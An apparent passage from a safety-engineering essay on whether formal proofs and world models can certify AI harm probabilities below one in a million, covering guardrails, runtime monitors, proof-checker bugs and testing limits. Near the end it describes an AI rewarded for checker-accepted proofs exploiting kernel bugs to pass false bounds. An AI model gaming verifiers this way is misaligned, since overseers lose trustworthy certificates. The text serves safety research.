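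Some ranges raise the bound relatively little. Increasing the upper limit on the tank's jam probability from 0.001 to 0.0017 makes the bound about five times higher. Unpredictable human behavior can raise it much more. Suppose an operator may close the valve by hand for one hour a day, and nobody is willing to put a probability on when. If the operator chooses the hour in advance, two jams next to that hour are enough for a spill, and the worst-case risk is about 3 × 10⁻⁶. If the operator can react to what has happened, the worst choice is to wait for two jams in a row and then close the valve. Hardly any real operator would do this, but allowing for it raises the bound to 2.2 × 10⁻⁵, a thousand times the original figure.

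Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using nondeterminism for human behaviour, which has this drawback. They think the alternative, an accurate model of people, would itself amount to a general AI system. The drawback is smaller if engineers can justify some restriction on what people do, such as a rule that nobody touches the valve after a jam.

Treating related quantities as separate also widens bounds. Suppose the engineers allow a different jam probability for each hour of the day and estimate each one using only its own part of the log, about 417 hours. Even for an hour of the day with no recorded jam, the upper limit would be about 0.015 at the same overall confidence. The bound on a spill would be at least 7 × 10⁻⁵, over 600 times the figure from the pooled log.

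*Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) avoids this loss by estimating the shared quantities on which many transition probabilities depend. This left substantially less uncertainty than separate intervals for each probability. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) achieves a similar gain when a model splits into parts with fewer unknown probabilities. Its method can bound worst-case performance in the unknown model with high confidence after any number of observations.

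If nobody has ever seen a transition, the interval for its probability starts at zero, so the opponent can also decide whether the transition exists. According to *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026), verifying complicated specifications then becomes a kind of game and needs a special type of automaton.

### A bound from many theories

Bengio and colleagues' guardrail uses a set of theories about the world that shrinks as data arrive. It starts with a countable list of theories, each with a prior probability, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every observation. It then ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. An action's harm bound is the highest probability of harm under any remaining theory.

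The proof uses a supermartingale, as the certificates for small probabilities do, and does not require the data to be independent. If the true theory is on the list, the expected value of one divided by its posterior never rises. The chance that its posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is therefore at most δ. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail never discards that theory, and its bounds hold at every step.

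The two main assumptions are that the guardrail can calculate the posteriors and that the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero. Bengio and colleagues could calculate the posteriors exactly only because their example was small. They show what can go wrong when the true theory is not on the list, using a fair coin and two theories, one that favours heads and one that favours tails to the same degree. The posterior switches forever between near-certainty in one wrong theory and near-certainty in the other.

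At a threshold of one in a million, the prior on the truth matters a lot. The chance δ that the bounds fail adds to the risk, so δ must be below one in a million. Suppose we set it to 5 × 10⁻⁷. The experiment with the exploding gambling machine had 1,024 equally likely theories, so α would have to be below 4.9 × 10⁻¹⁰. For a serious world model, suppose the prior halves with every extra bit needed to describe a theory, and the truth takes 100 bits. Then α must be below 4 × 10⁻³⁷, and a theory with that share of the posterior could block an action.

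Data quickly eliminate some theories even at this level. If each observation is twice as likely under the truth as under a rival with the same prior, about 121 observations are enough to discard the rival. But data can't eliminate a theory that has made the same predictions as the truth about everything seen so far. One such theory is that the tank's valve works normally until some future date and then jams for good. If this theory takes 20 more bits to state than the truth does, its posterior stays at about a millionth of the truth's until that date, far above α. The guardrail would have to treat a spill as certain from then on. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might limit such overcaution.

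A weaker form of the theorem doesn't discard any theories. It multiplies each theory's posterior by the probability of harm under that theory, takes the largest product, and divides it by δ times the prior of the true theory. In the gambling example with δ at 5 × 10⁻⁷, this division makes the largest product about 2 billion times larger, which could easily push the bound above 1.

The experiment involved much higher risks. One limit the guardrails enforced was a 10 percent chance of harm per action. If every action reached that limit, the chance of an explosion over 25 actions would be 93 percent. A good average can also mislead. With a large α, the bounds were correct much more often than the theorem guarantees, but the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, so the good average came from less dangerous actions.

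### Checking learned perception against data

Recent work applies interval models to neural networks that interpret camera images. The verifier uses a table instead of analysing the network itself. For each situation, the table gives an interval for how often each error occurs.

Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, did this for an automatic braking system that uses YOLO11, a standard object detector:

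1. They divided the distance to the obstacle into bins and counted how often the detector saw the obstacle in each.
2. They calculated a confidence interval for each bin, strict enough that all the intervals are correct at once with the chosen confidence.
3. They widened each interval, because the detection rate also varies within a bin. A simple curve fitted to all the data gave the amount.

The third step assumes that the fitted curve varies at least as much within each bin as the true detection rate does. The theorem holds only under this assumption, and the paper leaves a theoretical study of it to future work.

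The data were 181,000 images from 500 drives in CARLA, a driving simulator. In 500 separate braking tests, the car crashed 330 times, which puts the true crash probability between 0.62 and 0.70. The full method's interval contained this whole range for every bin width tested, while an earlier method without confidence intervals never did. This is good evidence that the widening matters, but a car that crashes in two of three tests provides little evidence about risks of one in a million.

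A tiny threshold would require much more data. Bins 5 metres wide would each hold roughly 4,300 images. Even if the detector never missed the obstacle in a bin, the data would still be consistent with a miss rate as high as about 0.0017 per image. The calculation also treats images as independent, although hundreds come from the same drive.

In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) add a check for new environments. They first build an interval model from data and certify a bound on the probability of failure. They then use data from the new environment to calculate the Bayesian probability that the error rates there lie within the model's intervals. The guarantee therefore has two parts, a bound on the probability of failure if the model still applies and a stated confidence that it does.

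Peper and colleagues first tested their method on a simulated agent that had to reach a waypoint without hitting a barrier. From ten starting positions, the certified probability of success was between 0.69 and 0.84. This bound was very loose, because the agent succeeded in all 4,000 test runs in the original environment. Confidence that the model applied in that environment was between 0.65 and 0.78, but it fell to zero when a large bias in the agent's estimates cut the success rate to between 2.5 and 50.5 percent. The method therefore detected large changes, but the researchers left smaller ones out of the comparison because they could not label them conclusively.

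The second test was mountain car, a standard exercise in which a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill. A network estimated the car's position from noisy images. From two starting points close to the goal, with the car at or near top speed, the certified success probability was 0.9991. That leaves a failure bound of 0.0009, which is 900 times the one-in-a-million threshold. The model used only 100 images for each of its 1,008 states, too few to show that an error occurs less than about 3 percent of the time. The failure bound is still much lower than 3 percent, presumably because a fast car near the top reaches the goal despite most errors.

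Confidence in the model is the weaker part of the guarantee. If there is a 22 percent chance that the model doesn't apply, the overall risk could be 22 percent, however low the certified bound is. The reported confidence is also the median over all states, so the model could be wrong in nearly half of them without lowering the median. Peper and colleagues chose the median because the lowest value was often an artefact of states with little data.

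Another approach is to learn the certificate from data. In *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis*, Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025) train a neural network on recorded trajectories and bound the probability that the certificate fails on a new trajectory from the same distribution. The bound doesn't require a model of the dynamics, and the method works well in many dimensions. But a bound of one in a million still takes millions of trajectories, as it would if we simply counted failures, and the guarantee doesn't apply if the distribution changes.

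### Can any data set validate a model to one in a million?

One objection is that no realistic data set can support that figure. Even 3 million independent trials without a surprise would support it only for conditions like those in the trials. Dalrymple and colleagues say we should assume conditions will change, because powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations. Learned world models are especially vulnerable to such changes. *Reduced-Order Models* (2026) criticises the field for judging these models by how well they predict, when the decision to deploy them depends on what happens if they are wrong and whether anyone will know that beforehand. It adds that the first formal guarantee for such a model relied on assumptions nearly as restrictive as those of older linear methods.

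Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to AI safety rests on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This is a good reason to prefer a written model, but it doesn't support the figure of one in a million.

They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably would need an accurate picture of the world, so if AI can be that dangerous, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This doesn't seem to follow. A plan that would cause a catastrophe nine times in ten is extremely dangerous, but it requires a model that is right only about nine times in ten, while certifying the threshold requires a model whose errors lead to harm less than once in a million.

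Their stronger reply is that a world model need not be accurate if it is conservative. Their definition asks for a model that covers all relevant effects of the AI and, where feasible, overestimates what could happen. The tank proof is conservative because it uses only an upper limit on the chance of a jam. In some areas, the model could be a provably sound simplification of the laws of physics, but they acknowledge that physics alone doesn't reveal whether a molecule is toxic to humans. They suggest mixing strict models of machinery with weaker models of people. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) calls for learned models with a measured error, each paired with a symbolic version that a verifier can analyse, and for the two to develop together as an agent gains experience.

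Finally, a system can check its assumptions while it runs. Dalrymple and colleagues' self-driving car example includes monitors that compare conditions with the world model and switch to a backup system if the assumptions are about to fail. The backup has a smaller specification and a model with weaker assumptions.

Monitoring can greatly reduce the accuracy that the main model needs. Suppose a thermometer shuts off the tank's inflow in 99 of every 100 frosts. The unmodelled frost then adds 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ to the daily risk instead of 2.7 × 10⁻⁵, and the total stays below the threshold. But someone has to think of frost before installing a thermometer, whereas a float switch that stops the inflow when the tank is two-thirds full would, like the relief pipe, protect even against causes nobody thought of. *Reduced-Order Models* points out that this kind of design requires a monitor that engineers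 can verify. A float switch is easy to verify, but many of the harms people fear from advanced AI have no measurable quantity like the water level for a monitor to track.

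## How much confidence can the proof itself carry?

A certified bound can be wrong even if the world model is accurate, because the proof may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk calculation gives the probability of disaster only on the condition that its own argument is sound. If X means that the disaster happens and A that the argument is sound, then

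P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

In one example, a report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion. If one in a thousand arguments of this quality is flawed, and the probability of disaster is one in a thousand when the argument is flawed, the possibility of a flaw contributes one in a million to the total risk. That is a thousand times the report's figure.

For a threshold of one in a million, that contribution alone already reaches the limit. Improving the certified bound from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹² would lower the total by only about 0.1 percent. A very low bound leaves a margin for errors in the world model, but it can't make up for a mistake in its own proof.

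### How often are careful arguments wrong?

Ord and colleagues collected error rates from several fields. Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database, but the rate was estimated with a statistical model to be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in 1 to 2 percent of cases, although lives depend on it. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 percent of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

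Mathematics is probably more reliable, but one recent set of papers had a retraction rate of the same order. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45 percent came with code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. By mid-November, three of the roughly 400 papers without such code, or about 0.75 percent, had been retracted because of a sign error.

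Ord and colleagues' main test case is the Large Hadron Collider, but they also examine the safety argument for an older machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider. Some people feared that it might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years, and physicists used this fact to bound the risk at 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of being flawed, which is 1.5 million times the bound.

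Nobody would have been left to observe the Earth's destruction, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out this flaw in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist, speaking about black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Even if only one such argument in a billion were flawed, and only one flaw in a billion led to disaster, flawed arguments would contribute 10⁻¹⁸ to the probability of disaster, which is far more than 10⁻⁴⁰.

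### Flaws that don't raise the risk

If the argument is flawed, the true risk could also be lower than the estimate. Ord and colleagues reply that when an estimate is already close to zero, almost any other value is higher. This is true, but many flaws don't make the conclusion false. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the collider argument, their new bound was 10⁻¹² per year, lower than the old one.

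A more recent example comes from group theory, the mathematics of symmetry. The published proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem was wrong, but Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, notes that the theorem itself is true. Similarly, if the engineers had miscounted the tank's dangerous runs of jams as 12 instead of 22, their claimed bound would have been too low, but the tank would still have met the threshold.

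The chance of harm when the proof is flawed may be far below one in a thousand, but the flawed proof can't provide that estimate. It has to come from other evidence, and there is much less of that for a new kind of AI system than for a pressure valve design that has been built thousands of times.

A second argument can supply some of it. The Large Hadron Collider's safety case had three layers:

1. Several theories imply that any tiny black hole would quickly decay.
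2. If it didn't decay, it would probably be unable to shed its electric charge, and then cosmic rays would have produced black holes that got stuck in the Earth long ago.
3. If it were stable and neutral and could swallow the Earth quickly, similar black holes would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

Three arguments that each fail once in a hundred times would all fail together once in a million, if their failures were independent. Arguments that share a weakness can fail together more often. Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in software in 1986 by running 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs each. The versions failed on the same inputs far too often for the failures to be independent.

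Simulation is a useful second check on a bound computed in a model. The chance that a system gets through 3 million runs unharmed and then does harm on its first use is at most 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, however dangerous the system is. If one proof in a thousand is flawed, requiring both a proof and this test limits the risk from flawed proofs to 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ for that first use. The test protects only against mistakes in the proof, not against mistakes in the world model and specification, which the proof and the simulator share.

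### What can fail when a computer checks the proof?

Proof checkers catch the slips that produced most of the error rates above. The remaining dangers lie mainly around the proof.

The specification may not mean what its authors intended. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) demonstrates this with Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 6 − 20 equals 0. Karazoupis required the sum of the two primes minus the even number to equal zero, instead of requiring the sum to equal the number, so 3 and 3 counted as a solution for every even number from 6 upwards. Six separate checks correctly accepted the proof, because the statement it proved was true, but that statement was not Goldbach's conjecture.

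The same slip could ruin a safety proof. Suppose the engineers define a spill as "capacity minus water level is below zero" and use natural numbers for both. The difference can never be below zero, so every policy gets a certified harm probability of exactly 0.

Translating prose into formal language is another source of error. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow doesn't correspond to the accompanying written proof. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in ordinary mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem. Any valid formal proof is enough for a safety bound, even if it differs from the written one, but the formal *statement* has to match the world model and specification that people agreed on.

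The program that runs may also differ from the program in the proof, because compilers, which turn source code into machine code, have bugs. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a machine-checked proof about a complete compiled program, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

Checkers also have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. Lean's kernel, the core program that checks proofs, accepted it because of a missing check. An older version of nanoda, an independent checker, also accepted it because of an unrelated bug, as de Moura explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, wrote at the time that he knew of no case of an independent checker catching an error that a kernel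 had missed. Two days later, an AI specialised in cybersecurity had found several more bugs in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them.

Computer arithmetic also causes errors, such as the rounding that invalidated many of the certificates Chatterjee and colleagues computed. A well-known textbook proved a binary search program correct by assuming that integers have no size limit. Java's standard library used the same method for nine years before anyone noticed that it failed on very large lists, where adding two positions gave a number too big to store. Hardware can be at fault too. Intel's 1993 Pentium chip got some divisions wrong, a flaw that affected 3 to 5 million processors.

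Verified systems have a good record. In 2011 Yang and colleagues tested many C compilers with randomly generated programs and found hundreds of bugs. In CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof, they found errors only in the parts the proof did not cover. In 2017 Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three verified distributed systems, mostly where verified code met unverified code. Verification seems to be reliable for the parts of a system it covers, but a safety engineer has to consider the other parts too.

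### The limits of reliability testing

Testing the finished system could reveal many of these mistakes, including some in the specification. But two papers from 1993 show that testing can provide little support for claims that risk is extremely low.

Littlewood and Strigini considered how much a record without failures should reassure us. Suppose that at first we consider every failure rate equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, the probability of getting through another s hours is

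t / (t + s).

A system that has run for a thousand hours without failure has only an even chance of running another thousand without failure. It would need a clean record of about a million years for the chance of failure over the next year to be one in a million. Better prior evidence can shorten the test required, but then most of the confidence comes from that evidence and not from the test.

Butler and Finelli made a similar point about aircraft software. If the probability of failure on a ten-hour flight is 10⁻⁹, the first failure appears after 10¹⁰ hours of testing on average, which is 1.1 million years on one computer or 114 years on 10,000. Running several independently written programs and taking a vote doesn't avoid the problem, because showing that they fail independently takes just as much testing.

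Real bugs can be this elusive. SQLite is one of the most thoroughly tested programs in the world, but *Breaking the WAL* (Sverre, 2026) describes a bug that had been in it since 2010. SQLite's developers seem to have learned of it only in 2026, and they could never reproduce it without adding code to trigger it.

Assurance researchers have since looked for ways to combine a modest amount of testing with a proof. In 2012 Littlewood and Rushby analysed a system with a complicated main channel and a backup simple enough that it might be perfect. Suppose the main channel fails once in a thousand uses, and the backup has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing any flaw at all. Whether the backup has a flaw was settled when engineers built it, so it doesn't depend on which use makes the main channel fail. Even if a flawed backup fails every time, the two fail together with probability at most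 one in a million per use. Two ordinary failure rates can't be multiplied like this without a proof of independence. (Someone who is unsure of both figures still has to consider whether they might be wrong for the same reason.)

This figure doesn't simply add up over time. Over many thousands of uses, the main channel will almost certainly fail at least once, but the total risk can't exceed the one-in-a-thousand chance that the backup is flawed. Similarly, if a proof covers a system's whole lifetime, the risk is at most the certified bound plus the chance that the proof is flawed. Meeting a lifetime threshold of one in a million therefore requires either near-certainty about the proof or good evidence that a flaw would probably be harmless.

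Regulators also accept proofs as part of the evidence. Since 2011, the aviation standard DO-333 has let manufacturers replace some software tests with formal analysis, as long as they justify the method's soundness. They still have to test the software on the computer that will run it.

### Proofs written by AI

Until recently, the main objection to machine-checked proofs was the labour they required. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, AI agents wrote its 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days with occasional high-level instructions from one researcher. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that a team of 1,000 agents then produced another proof of the theorem, one-seventh as long, in 28.7 hours.

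The classification of finite simple groups is a much longer proof, about 15,000 pages by some 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how agents under human direction turned it into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. They found 34 noteworthy problems in the published arguments, and many minor ones. The most substantial was the faulty proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues took a different route to the theorem in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

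The checker goes through every step, so nobody needs to read 43 million lines to trust the result. A certificate for a complicated controller could be just as long. In Ord and colleagues' formula, this checking removes most ordinary reasoning mistakes from P(not A).

The rest of P(not A) hardly changes. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, and Anthropic used a separate program to confirm that the statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's main library. In the second experiment, the agents also received 60 statements to prove and the definitions they needed. A specification of harm for a power grid might run to thousands of lines of definitions, and there would be no agreed version to compare it with. People would have to read these lines and test them on cases with known answers. For example, the tank's specification should reject a policy that opens the valve only every second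 hour. This test would expose a definition under which spills are impossible.

AI also makes bugs in checkers more dangerous. An honest mistake is very unlikely to produce the exact input that Lean's kernel would wrongly accept. But if an AI system is rewarded for every proof Lean accepts, and the bound it has to prove is false, it can succeed only by exploiting a bug. The Collatz "disproof" got past two checkers this way, so treating their failures as independent would have been a mistake. The bug can also be outside the kernel. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows a short, nonsensical proof that appeared to pass because of a bug in how Lean handles text.

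Lean's developers responded by adding more checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) presents one that Claude wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision, and a second version in another programming language. Any remaining errors are most likely in the compiler or supporting software, and the same error is unlikely to affect both versions. For an important safety proof, running all the checkers takes little effort and seems clearly worthwhile.

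### Dickson's critique

The best-known case against relying on formal verification for AI safety is Dickson's *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (2024). It accepts that the proofs may be correct but argues that they concern symbols, while the harms people fear happen in the physical world. Engineers verified some of the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, for instance, but this did not prove that the rover would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly 20 percent of the risk, so on those figures perfect software would lower the failure rate from 50 to 40 percent.

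Dickson adds that the worst AI threats are too complicated to model and that nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough. In 2022, simulating 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life was close to the limit of what scientists could do, but predicting the effects of a new virus might require simulating a whole human body. Dickson expected AI to help much more with proofs than with modelling or specification.

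A commenter on the Alignment Forum called this a straw man. Dalrymple and colleagues don't propose to simulate human bodies, and the related proposals include much narrower guarantees, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain listed pathogens. Dickson also says they hope to guarantee a failure rate of zero, although their framework allows an upper bound on the probability of harm. In the LessWrong discussion of *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, Steve Omohundro, who had proposed provably safe systems with Max Tegmark, replied that engineers can design new systems to be verifiable, so they don't need to verify arbitrary ones. He also cited forecasts that AI would prove theorems at PhD level by 2026.

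The forecast was right, and Dickson's expectation about where AI would help was largely right too. The striking results of 2026 are in mathematics and software, where exact statements already exist or are fairly easy to write. Such statements are missing elsewhere, as another participant in the discussion explained. A program can come with a proof that it never runs two motors in opposite directions, but it is hard even to *state* that a program will never send a series of innocent-looking requests that sets off an unknown bug in someone else's server. Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, similarly supports using AI to write verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

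Dickson's last objection applies even to narrow specifications. A proof that a certain DNA synthesiser can't make smallpox doesn't show that the machine on the bench has the same circuits as the one in the proof and no hidden modifications. Checking this is even harder for users of an AI system on a distant server. Someone they trust would have to inspect the hardware and software, and keep doing so for as long as the system runs.
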